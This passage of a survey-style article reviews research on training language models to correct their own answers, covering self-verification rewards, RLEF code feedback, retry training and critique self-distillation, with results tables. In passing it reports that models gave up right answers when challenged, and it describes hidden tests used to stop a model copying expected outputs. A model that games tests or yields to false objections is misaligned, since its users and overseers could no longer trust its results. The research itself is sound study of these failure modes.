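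The gains over models trained only to imitate correct solutions were modest. The best of those models reached 26.2% on GSM8K. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.6% with ReVISE and 30.8% with the best alternative. Lee and colleagues tested whether the model used its earlier attempt by comparing refinement with stopping at the first answer and with discarding that answer and starting again. Refinement did best, but the comparison may favour it somewhat because the new starts used random sampling, while the refinements always took the most probable next token.

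### Rewarding only the check

Training can also leave out correction and reward only a model's judgement of its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. At each step, the model answered a batch of maths problems and a program marked the answers. The model then judged a selection of them and earned a reward only for each correct judgement. Half of the selected answers were right and half were wrong, so calling them all right, or all wrong, would succeed only half the time.

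The models became better at both solving problems and judging solutions. The table compares them with models trained on the same problems for the same number of steps but rewarded only for solving. The last column shows a third kind of training, which alternated between the two rewards.

| Average over six maths tests | Rewarded for solving: accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Rewarded for judging: accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Alternating rewards: accuracy (%) |
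|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 | 40.3 |

The reverse did not hold. Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions (45.6% before and 46.0% after), while training to judge raised it to 62.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training led to almost the same accuracy (68.8% and 69.5%), so the difference may shrink as models get larger.

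The models rewarded for solving may have been a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after that training, but Jiang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the same model before any training and 79.5% after training it to solve the same problems. On the 2025 AIME problems, Chen and colleagues reported the higher score, 18.1% against 9.6%. Differences in response length or scoring could explain part of the discrepancy. Still, the finding that learning to judge also helps with solving has some independent support. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the check in PAG, both first-attempt and final accuracy rose.

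Chen and colleagues suggest that the models answered in fewer tokens because they had learned to check their work only when something was wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems and let the models continue. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the base model or the model trained to solve. However, Wu and colleagues found that trained models notice inserted mistakes like these much more easily than natural ones. The test also had no separate correction turn, so it doesn't measure how often the models fix their own wrong answers or break their right ones.

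When training a model to judge answers, using fresh answers from the current model matters as much as it does when training corrections. Jiang and colleagues trained one model to check answers sampled once at the start and another to check answers sampled again after each update. On a test of judging maths solutions, the first scored 72.0 and the second 78.1.

### When an objection comes from outside

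All of these models learned to revise without feedback and were also tested without it. In ordinary use, people and programs will also dispute a model's answers, sometimes wrongly. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested this by showing models a counter-argument from another model after each answer. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B gave in to almost any argument. When Gemma was right and the challenger wrong, Gemma ended on the right answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% when the challenger was right.

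Abbasloo and Cheng then trained both models with SCoRe. The models' first answers improved, but when challenged, the models still abandoned right answers about as often as the base models did. Learning to keep a right answer after a neutral request evidently did not teach them to defend it against an argument.

Their own method, Self-Disagreement, gets the arguments from the model being trained. The model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context without seeing the answer key, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and then gives a final answer. It argues against both right and wrong answers. The reward covers its first and final answers and its judgment, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for refusing a valid objection. When eleven leading models argued against them, models trained this way abandoned right answers less often than the other trained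 models did, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2 9B. Removing the content of the objections, along with the reward that depended on it, reduced the gain by half to two thirds. Training on objections the model wrote itself therefore carried over to objections from models not used in training, including stronger ones.

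## Training on correction turns that always carry feedback

In programming, a computer can test a model's answer immediately, and the model can read the results before it tries again. Training on such turns should teach a model to use feedback, but it puts little pressure on the model to look for errors on its own. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *RLEF* (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models to write programs, read test results and revise.

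### How RLEF trains a model on test results

The problems come from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Each problem has a few public tests, often only one, and a larger set of private tests hidden from the model. The model writes a Python program, and a script runs it on the public tests. If any test fails, the model receives the failing input with the expected and actual output, an error message, or a notice that the program was too slow or used too much memory. The message also includes the request "Give it another try". The dialogue stops when a program passes all the public tests or the model has made three attempts. The last program is then run on all the tests, public and private.

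One problem asks for the largest remainder possible when one number in a given range of whole numbers is divided by another in the same range. For the range 8 to 26, the trained 70-billion-parameter model's first program printed 13, and the feedback gave the expected output, 12. Its second program tried every divisor and exceeded the time limit. Its third calculated the best divisor directly and passed every test.

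A dialogue earns a reward of 1 if its last program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code incurs a penalty of 0.2, because in early runs the models sometimes wrote invalid code before their final attempt. Another penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The private tests guard against the model copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

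Gehring and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares rewards with a separate value model's predictions, whereas GRPO compares them with a group average. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single dialogue of up to three attempts.

| Solved (%) | Validation set, before | Validation set, after | Test set, before | Test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 4.1 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
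| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9 | 17.2 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.9 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 40.1 |

The gains are large for every model, although Gehring and colleagues in their text give 38.0% instead of 40.1% for the largest. The gains are smaller when the models get more attempts. With 100 responses per problem and ten submissions, the 70B model rose from 50.3% to 54.5% on the test set, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.8% to 28.7%.

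Imitation achieved much less, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful dialogues from the 70B model and fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 models on the final programs. The models then solved 10.0% and 27.2% of the test set, slightly less than before fine-tuning.

### What remains without the dialogue

Gehring and colleagues also had the models write three independent programs per problem, without feedback or earlier programs in the context. On the test set, the 8B model's score with independent programs fell from 11.8% to 9.7% after RLEF, while its score in the dialogue rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. Its whole gain on these problems therefore depended on the dialogue. The 70B model improved in both settings, from 26.2% to 30.3% with independent programs and from about 27.5% to 40.1% in the dialogue, so it also got better at writing programs from scratch.

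In independent attempts, however, the model has no earlier answer to revise. Gehring and colleagues provided a closer comparison by training Llama 3.1 8B without showing it any test results, keeping the reward unchanged. The model always wrote three programs, even if an earlier one passed, and between programs it received only a request to try again. It solved 12.2% of the validation problems and 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 17.2% and 16.0% for the model trained with feedback.

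Reading test results during training clearly helped, but this comparison can't show whether the benefit lasts without them. Testing that would require asking the model trained with feedback to revise every program, right or wrong, without seeing test results. Gehring and colleagues did not report such a run.

Later versions of this training may make the first attempt depend even more on the feedback that follows. *MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO to dialogues that include test results and scores up to 6 percentage points higher than earlier methods. It credits a failed program when a later revision succeeds. Suppose a first program passes 30% of the tests and one of its revisions passes all of them. Under the rule used in the main experiments, the first program's reward rises from 0.3 to 1, the same as if it had passed every test itself. This encourages programs whose failures are informative,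 but weakens the incentive to get the first one right.

### Feedback from an unrelated problem

Before RLEF, the Llama models often repeated the same program even when the feedback showed an error. Afterwards, they made larger changes and repaired more errors of every kind. They may have learned to use the feedback, or only to try something different each time.

To separate these explanations, Gehring and colleagues replaced the test results with errors from another problem, chosen at random. They produced these errors by running one of that problem's incorrect solutions on its public tests. If none of the incorrect solutions failed those tests, they showed the model an error from a program that only reports that it is unfinished. They ran 20 dialogues on each of the 282 validation and test problems, 5,640 in total.

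The trained models repaired far fewer errors with the unrelated feedback. The chance that a single dialogue produced a correct program (pass@1) was lower than with real feedback, and the gap grew as the models got more turns. Gehring and colleagues show the size of this drop only in plots. The chance that at least one of ten dialogues produced a correct program (pass@10) fell only slightly.

The drop in pass@1 is good evidence that the models used the content of the feedback, since varied guessing alone should have worked about as well when the feedback was useless. The drop in pass@10 was small, which suggests that the models had also learned to vary their guesses. When the feedback was useless, they still produced a series of different programs, and over ten dialogues one of them was often right.

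This test does not measure intrinsic self-correction, because the dialogue still ended when a program passed the real public tests. Every request to try again therefore meant, correctly, that the last program was wrong, and the model lost only the details of the feedback. It also had no chance to spoil a program that passed those tests, just as in Huang and colleagues' runs with the answer key.

The unrelated feedback may also have done harm, because it described inputs and errors that had nothing to do with the problem. A model trained to trust test results might have tried to fix faults that did not exist, so the drop may reflect misleading feedback as well as the loss of useful feedback. Asking the model to revise every program, including the correct ones, without giving any feedback would avoid both difficulties.

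### When the only feedback is a request to try again

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* reduces the feedback to a sentence such as "Let's try again". In its training method, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), the model answers a maths question and receives this request only if the answer is wrong, so the request itself signals an error. A right answer ends the episode.

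Telling a model that its answer is wrong can help it get the next one right, even if it has become no better at mathematics. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.7, the right answer with probability 0.2 and other wrong answers with probability 0.1. If it is told that the first answer was wrong and rules it out, its chance of being right on the next try rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. A model trained only on single answers often fails to rule out the rejected answer. In about 70% of the cases where such a model failed five times, it gave the same answer every time.

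UFO gives the model two incentives to change its answer. Each later attempt is another chance to earn the reward, and a penalty grows with the share of repeated answers. The reward also shrinks with each turn, by half in one version, so earlier success earns more.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on maths questions, allowing up to five attempts at each. Their main result is a gain of up to 14% on held-out maths questions, compared with a model trained on single answers. The table shows the share of questions solved within five attempts on the maths set and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge not used in this training.

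| Solved within five attempts (%) | Maths, trained on single answers | Maths, trained with UFO | MMLU, trained on single answers | MMLU, trained with UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.8 | 83.6 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.7 | 88.5 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.1 | 93.0 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.9 | 64.8 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.7 | 92.2 | 71.1 | 82.8 |

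The MMLU gains are weak evidence of better reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so learning not to repeat earlier answers could produce the whole improvement. Ruling out one wrong answer helps less on open-ended maths questions, so the gains of 5 to 11 points there are stronger evidence.

Accuracy on the first attempt changed little. In one comparison, the models trained on several turns were slightly more accurate than the model trained on single answers, and in another they were about equal. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly found that, on a set of logic puzzles, neither critiques nor bare verdicts improved first attempts much under ordinary multi-turn training, though critiques can improve them with an additional training step.

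The UFO researchers also removed the request itself. A model trained with the request but tested with a blank in its place still did better than a model trained and tested with blanks. This doesn't show that the gain outlasts the feedback, because the episode still ended at the first right answer, so even a blank turn meant that the previous answer was wrong.

None of these tests asked a model to reconsider a right answer, so the break rate is unknown. A model that never repeats an answer would have a break rate of 100%.

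### How much of the gain comes from retrying

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, estimated how much critiques add to plain retries. They gave thirteen open models up to ten attempts per problem, without training them. After a wrong answer, a model tried again with no critique, with a critique it had written itself, or with one from another model. A right answer always ended the episode, so even a retry without a critique showed that the previous answer was wrong.

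| Gain from first to tenth attempt (points) | Plain retry | Own critique | Best outside critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Plain retries produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that models achieved with the best outside critique, so a model can improve a lot over several attempts without using the content of a critique. The last column is somewhat inflated because Cupiał and colleagues chose the most helpful critic for each model after seeing the results.

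The choice of model receiving the critiques explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, while the choice of critic explained only 1% to 12%. Models that solved similar numbers of problems on the first attempt could still gain very different amounts afterwards. This supports training models to use feedback as a skill separate from solving problems on the first attempt.

### Models that replace the missing feedback

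Two later experiments trained models with outside feedback and then had them produce a substitute for it. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) did this with test results in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. Their models first learned to predict what a program prints by working through it step by step. They then learned to solve problems in a dialogue like RLEF's, with real test results. After training, the model predicted its own program's output for each public test without seeing the expected output. It then compared its prediction with the expected output and decided whether to submit the program or rewrite it.

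The public tests are part of the problem, and everything else in the context comes from the model. No external check decides when the dialogue ends, so this is intrinsic self-correction by a model that had real feedback in training. Maimon and colleagues found gains in every multi-turn configuration they tested, and describe the loss compared with running the code as relatively small. CWM, a code model from Meta, correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% of the time on one set of problems and 86.5% on another. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was correct 68.4% and 76.5% of the time.

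The result shows that a model can keep correcting itself after losing its test results, but practice with those results may not be the reason. The models were also trained separately to predict outputs, including on about 143,000 examples in the reinforcement learning stage. In preliminary runs, Maimon and colleagues tried switching from real to predicted results partway through training. This did about as well as using real results throughout, so they kept to real results, which was simpler.

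In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with a teacher model that wrote a critique after each wrong answer. The teacher could be the same model as the student, because it could see the reference solution or test results and the student could not. The student received a reward if it reached the right answer within the allowed number of turns. In the tests with a teacher, fewer than 1% of the critiques revealed the answer.

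When a teacher was present, Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to use critiques on tasks very different from the maths problems it had trained on. Its average score on visual patterns, programming and language puzzles rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while training on single answers left the score unchanged. Before training, the model sometimes repeated its answer word for word after a precise correction.

To test the student without a teacher, Klissarov and colleagues also trained it to predict the teacher's critiques from the conversation alone, without the reference solution. The student then criticised and revised its own answers. Its performance improved a lot and even exceeded that of a model with a teacher that had the solution. Klissarov and colleagues consider the training on critiques essential to this result, which suggests that training the student only to follow critiques would have achieved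 much less.

That result calls for some caution, since it would be surprising if a model's own critiques were better than those of a teacher who has the solution. Klissarov and colleagues show it in a plot and do not explain how each dialogue ended. In their other tests, a verifier stopped the dialogue at the first right answer. If it did so here too, the model was still being told when its answer was wrong, and it had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

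### Richer feedback for agents

Agents receive feedback at almost every step, because each action produces an observation. Removing one message may not remove the information in it. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), an agent that could no longer see an error message ran another command and got the same error in all nine cases.

In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) added information to this ordinary feedback during training and removed the additions for testing. Their agents carried out simulated science experiments and used software tools on behalf of a user. In the first half of training, the feedback sometimes included a suggested next action. In the second half, it sometimes included more detail about the results of actions, such as the current folder in the output of a file command. Each addition appeared with a probability of 0.5. The agents always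 received the ordinary feedback, in both training and testing.

Agents trained this way scored 2.8 points higher on average than agents trained with ordinary feedback only, across two Qwen3 models and three training algorithms. The benefit therefore lasted after the extra feedback was removed, although these agents took steps in an environment rather than revising complete answers. But on AppWorld, a harder set of tasks, the agents never earned a reward even with the extra feedback, so they had nothing to learn from.

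Some agents became less ready to question the requests and tools they were given. In one group of tasks, the user's request lacks necessary information, and in another, none of the available tools can do what the user wants. The agent should point out the problem in both cases. With the richer feedback, one version of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 41% to 34% on the first group, and one version of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 52% to 48% on the second. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints made the agents too ready to act on whatever they read.

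| Change with richer feedback (points) | Missing information | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | −2 | +9 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | −7 | +6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | −3 | +8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | +1 | −4 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 0 | +2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | +7 | −1 |

Over-reliance is possible, but the full results don't establish it. The smaller model got worse at noticing missing information under all three algorithms but better at noticing missing tools, and the larger model showed no clear pattern. The scores are also the best of many checkpoints, so differences of a few points are less reliable. Still, the concern applies to self-correction, because a model that has learned to follow whatever feedback it gets may have had little practice doubting its own answer.

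Yuan and colleagues also found that training was stable when all attempts in a GRPO group received the same extra feedback in the same situation, but success rates swung widely when the feedback varied within a group. When it varies, an attempt may beat the rest of its group only because it received more help. Mixing correction turns with and without feedback could cause the same problem unless every attempt in a group gets the same treatment.

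## Training a model to answer as if it had already seen the critique

After training on test results, the smaller of Gehring and colleagues' current Llama models wrote better programs only when it could still read those results. Critiques are often available only during training, because a person or a stronger model has to write them. A developer would then want the critiques to improve the model's first answer, before it receives any feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this problem reinforcement learning from text feedback, and they test two solutions in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Both aim to improve first attempts, and training can do that without making the model better at correcting an answer.

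The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The critic read the problem and the learner's solution but no answer key, and it ended each critique with a verdict. The learner then revised its answer once. In most runs, the dialogue ended early if the first attempt was right.

### Why better revisions need not improve first attempts

Let *x* be the question, *y*₁ the first attempt, *c* the critique and *y*₂ the revision. The right-or-wrong rewards for the two attempts are again *r*₁ and *r*₂. Ordinary training on two turns maximises the average of

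*r*₁ + *r*₂.

If no critique is available in use, only the average of *r*₁ matters.

Given a prompt *x*, the model writes its first attempt *y*₁ with probability π(*y*₁ | *x*). Given the prompt, that attempt and a critique *c*, it writes a revision *y*₂ with probability π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁, *c*). Both probabilities depend on the same weights, but rewarding the revision directly raises only the second. For example, the model may learn to recheck any step that a critique mentions, which doesn't help when there is no critique.

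Ending the dialogue at the first right answer can further weaken the incentive to be right on the first attempt. If the unused turn earns no reward, a right first attempt earns a total of 1, the same as a wrong attempt followed by a right revision. A model that usually succeeds after a critique then gains little by being right the first time, unless later rewards are discounted.

Song and colleagues measured both attempts on three kinds of puzzle, with 200 test puzzles of each kind. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out from five people's statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie. In Shortest Path, it finds a route through a small grid with blocked cells or answers that there is none. In Binary Matrix, it gives the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero.

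| Accuracy (%) | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | Binary Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before training | 5.8 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| First attempt, trained on single answers | 37.3 | 38.5 | 12.5 |
| First attempt, trained on two turns | 35.2 | 38.4 | 95.0 |
| After a critique, before training | 11.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| After a critique, trained on two turns | 63.6 | 83.6 | 97.8 |

On the first two puzzles, two-turn training improved first attempts no more than training on single answers did. The difference on Knights and Knaves is about four puzzles out of 200. Revisions improved much more. Assuming the model didn't change any right answers to wrong ones, it corrected about 44% of its wrong answers on Knights and Knaves after a critique, up from 6% before training.

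The gap on Shortest Path may be even larger than the scores show. According to Song and colleagues, a model trained on single answers got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid, so its 38.5% would be roughly the share of grids that have no route. The two-turn model scored nearly the same, which suggests that it also answered "infeasible" on its first attempt and looked for a route only after a critique told it that one existed.

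Binary Matrix is the exception, since two-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%. The untrained model solved only one grid in a thousand, so with 256 first attempts per step, two-turn training initially produced a correct one about once every four steps. With successes this rare, a few lucky ones could explain the difference between the two kinds of training. The model may also have learned a procedure during revisions that carried over to first attempts through the shared weights. An experiment with a trained verifier also found a gain that remained without the verifier, but the other two puzzles show that a developer cannot rely on such a transfer.

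### Learning the revision from the question alone

The first remedy, self-distillation, trains the model to give its revised answer straight away. The model makes a first attempt, reads the critique and writes a revision. Training then removes the first attempt and the critique from the context and makes a good revision more probable given only the question. The teacher and the student are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is access to the critique. The revision prompt requires a fresh solution that does not mention the critique, because a first answer would have no critique to mention.

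GRPO would calculate each revision's advantage from the average reward of all revisions in the group, but this fails when critiques work well. If each revision is right with probability *p*, all *N* revisions in a group receive the same reward with probability

*p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 8, this is 66%, so the model would learn nothing from about two thirds of the groups, even if most of its first attempts were still wrong.

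Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts, *b*₁, so that the advantage is *r*₂ − *b*₁. Suppose 2 of 8 first attempts are right and every revision is right. Then *b*₁ is 0.25 and each revision has an advantage of 0.75, where the usual method would give zero. A wrong revision would have an advantage of −0.25. As first attempts improve, *b*₁ approaches 1 and the advantage of a right revision shrinks towards zero.

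They also considered comparing each revision with the particular attempt it revised. This would usually give a noisier signal, and it would ignore correct revisions of correct answers, which may still be good solutions to learn from.

The model wrote the revision with a critique in its context and might rarely write the same text without one. The standard correction is to multiply each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁, *c*). This makes the update right on average, but the ratio for a whole answer is a product over all its tokens and can become extreme. On the 2024 AIME problems, the absolute value of the ratio's logarithm averaged 142, or a factor of about 10^62. Song and colleagues leave the ratio out and accept the bias. Versions that kept the ratio within set limits were less stable and scored lower. Imitating only the correct revisions,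 without weighting them by advantage, also did worse.

### Predicting the critique

The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique. After each attempt, the model is given the question and its answer, asked for a critique, and trained to imitate what the critic actually wrote. This imitation objective is added to two-turn reinforcement learning with a weight of 0.2. It doesn't include corrected answers, so any effect on first attempts has to come through the parameters that critiquing and answering share.

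Predicting critiques can help because a right-or-wrong reward contains little information when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand is right, it takes on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate reliably how a change in the model's weights would affect the reward. A critique gives the model something to learn from after every failure. Song and colleagues support this argument mathematically, but their analysis uses a simplified model and assumes that the attempts always come from the untrained model, so it applies only to early training.

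Two related methods aim to improve a model's first attempts through supervised fine-tuning. As *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes them, Critique Fine-Tuning trains a model to reproduce critiques written by a stronger model, while Self-Critique Fine-Tuning uses no outside critic. Instead, the model criticises and revises its own solution without knowing whether it was right, then learns from the revisions that succeed.

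### Better first attempts and better corrections

Both remedies greatly improved first attempts on the puzzles. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt and after a critique. The mathematics results come from models trained on 17,000 competition problems.

| Accuracy (%) | Two-turn training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
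| Shortest Path | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 98.9 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| MATH-500 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 → 14.2 | 8.8 → 18.5 | 8.3 → 25.0 |

On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, both methods' first attempts were more accurate than the two-turn model's answers, or within a point of them, even when that model had a critique. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH-500, training on single answers reached 52.6%, and self-distillation improved on that by 2.2 points and feedback modelling by 4.1. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, which probably made it easier for the models to apply what they had learned from the critiques. For stories, which a language model graded from 1 to 10, self-distillation did best, scoring 8.8 compared with 6.8 for training on single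 answers.

The higher scores after a critique come mostly from better first attempts. On Knights and Knaves, the net share of first-attempt errors corrected was 44% with two-turn training, 47% with self-distillation and 25% with feedback modelling. On Shortest Path, the shares were 73%, 36% and 75%. Neither self-distillation nor feedback modelling was consistently better than two-turn training at correcting errors on these puzzles, although the errors left after training were probably harder. On MATH-500, the share rose from 35% with two-turn training to 39% with self-distillation and 47% with feedback modelling. All these corrections followed an outside critique, so they do not measure intrinsic self-correction.

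A model can also give worse first answers than another model but respond better to feedback. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to respond well to a critic. On a chemistry test, its model scored 50.5% on its first answer and 61.0% after the critic's feedback, while a model trained with GRPO scored 56.0% and then 54.5%.

Some of the improvement in first attempts probably came from the critic's own knowledge. The critic had no answer key, but it was far larger than the learner and could often work out the answer. One published critique of a Shortest Path answer listed every cell on the route, and another gave the correct total for a maths problem in which the learner had added wrongly. A learner that copies such an answer into its revision and then trains on it is partly imitating the larger model. The comparison with the two-turn model is fair because that model received critiques from the same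 critic, but the model trained on single answers had no such help.

Song and colleagues tested what the wording of the critiques contributed by replacing each critique with one sentence giving the verdict. Self-distillation then did worse on both first attempts and revisions. Fewer revisions are likely to succeed after a bare verdict, so the model has fewer good answers to learn from.

### When the model writes its own critiques

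A model that has learned to predict critiques can write its own when there is no critic. It answers the question, criticises its answer and answers again with that critique in its context. In Song and colleagues' procedure, the model repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, and no checker stops it when it reaches a right answer. The procedure is therefore intrinsic self-correction, although the model had outside critiques in training.

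The researchers tested up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. In these experiments, training dialogues no longer ended at the first right answer, so the model also practised responding to critiques of right answers.

One version of the training nearly mixes correction turns with and without outside feedback. After each first attempt, the model wrote one revision with the outside critique in its context and another with its own critique. When the revision that followed its own critique was right, the reward made that critique more probable. But the update did not train the revision itself, so the model learned from only part of the turn without outside feedback.

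On MATH-500, models trained with and without this addition improved by similar amounts when they later criticised their own answers. Adding feedback modelling produced a clearly larger improvement. Apparently, a reward for helpful critiques was not enough to teach the model to criticise itself well, and the model benefited from examples from a stronger critic. Klissarov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

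The gains levelled off after a few rounds. Feedback modelling made them larger but did not increase the number of useful rounds. Song and colleagues plot accuracy after each round, which shows the net gain but not how many correct answers the model changed to incorrect ones.

### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

Self-distillation can also work without a revised answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, use the critique to judge every token of the original attempt. The same model reads its attempt once with the critique in its context and once without it. The advantage of each token is

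log π(token | question, critique, earlier tokens) − log π(token | question, earlier tokens).

If the critique lowers the probability of a mistaken token from 0.6 to 0.06, that token's advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training then makes the token less probable when there is no critique. A right-or-wrong reward instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

This kind of signal exists even when every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) describes a pilot with four Knights and Knaves puzzles that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved in 64 attempts. During further training with GRPO, the model solved one by chance. With a signal based on critiques of its own errors, it solved two of the other three. The pilot had only one run of each method.

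Kara and Ersoy tested what the added context should contain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward, a reference solution, or a critique from a 32-billion-parameter model. The critique copied the solver's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there. Average accuracy without any help in the context was 19.7% with the reward alone, 30.6% with reference solutions and 35.8% with critiques.

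They explain the difference with the advantages of individual tokens. The reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, even in a correct attempt, because it usually takes another route or uses other wording. The critique lowered probabilities mainly around the error. It also had to copy correct steps but not wrong ones. A correct step became less probable when the critique called it correct without copying it, and a wrong step became more probable when the critique copied it before correcting it, because language models tend to repeat text in their context.

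The ranking of the two kinds of context is based on little data. The test had 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy used each method's best result on them from any point in training. With 12 answers per problem, critiques led reference solutions by about 19 answers out of 360. The critic had also seen the reference solution, and its critique of a wrong answer continued to the correct final answer. Both kinds of context contained a full solution, so the experiment, which measured only first attempts, mainly compares two ways of presenting one.

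### How much of a revision to keep

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to criticise failed attempts. After a failure, the model writes a critique, then tries again with that critique in its context. The critic earns a reward if the new attempt succeeds. The solver also learns from the new attempt with the critique removed from the context, much as in self-distillation.

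The main difference is in how much each token counts. Lin and colleagues multiply its update by a weight,

π(token | question, earlier tokens) / π(token | question, critique, earlier tokens),

with an upper limit of 2. If a token has a probability of 0.8 with the critique and 0.4 without it, its weight is 0.5. If its probability without the critique is only 0.008, the weight falls to 0.01. Because each token has its own weight, the ratios do not multiply into the enormous factors that arise for whole answers. The solver learns most from steps it might have taken anyway, which keeps it from imitating text that depends on the critique. The cost is that it learns least from the steps where the critique made the most difference.

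Without a critique, Qwen3-8B averaged 75.3% on five maths tests after this training, compared with 68.3% after GRPO. On agent tasks such as online shopping and searching for answers, it averaged 57.8%, compared with 52.8%. Roughly two thirds of the gain over GRPO remained when Lin and colleagues removed the weights, so that every token counted equally. Averaged over the four groups of tasks in that comparison, GRPO scored about 63.8%, the method without the weights 67.8% and the full method 69.8%.

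On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the trained model's success rate also rose from 90.5% to 98% by the third attempt. This is weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems, because the critic's instructions state that the attempt failed and include its reward. The critiques still seem to have been useful. A single revision raised the success rate to 95.0%, the same as with critiques from a separate 20-billion-parameter model, and the trained critic used an average of 57 tokens, compared with 922 for the separate model.

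### Help other than a critique

The same approach works with information other than feedback on the model's answer. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents for simulated customer service and travel planning. During training, the model could see what a stronger agent had done on the same task, either as a list of its actions or as a hint summarising them. After training, it had to work without this information.

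Their method trains the model in two roles with the same weights. The teacher sees the extra information and learns to complete the task while staying close to what the student would do. The student sees only the task and learns from the teacher's attempts. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

α × (teacher's objective) + (1 − α) × (student's objective).

With α = 1, training updates only the teacher, and any improvement in the student comes through the shared weights, as it would for first attempts in two-turn training. With α = 0.5, both roles learn at once. Penaloza and colleagues found that this joint training worked better than training the teacher first and then the student. Smaller models were not automatically able to use the extra information, so the teacher needed training too. The method outperformed the usual combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, even when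 the imitation used the stronger agent's full reasoning. The improvement is again in first attempts, since the model never revises an answer.

In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents without rewards, using only the responses to their actions, such as the output of a tool. They used self-distillation, in which the teacher judged each action after seeing the response to it, while the student did not see the response. They also trained the model to predict the response. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B completed a simulated customer-service task in at least one of four tries.

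| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2 |
| Predicting feedback only | 20.1 |
| Self-distillation only | 29.4 |
| Both | 38.7 |

Learning to predict feedback thus made the agent worse unless another method also trained its actions. Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this.

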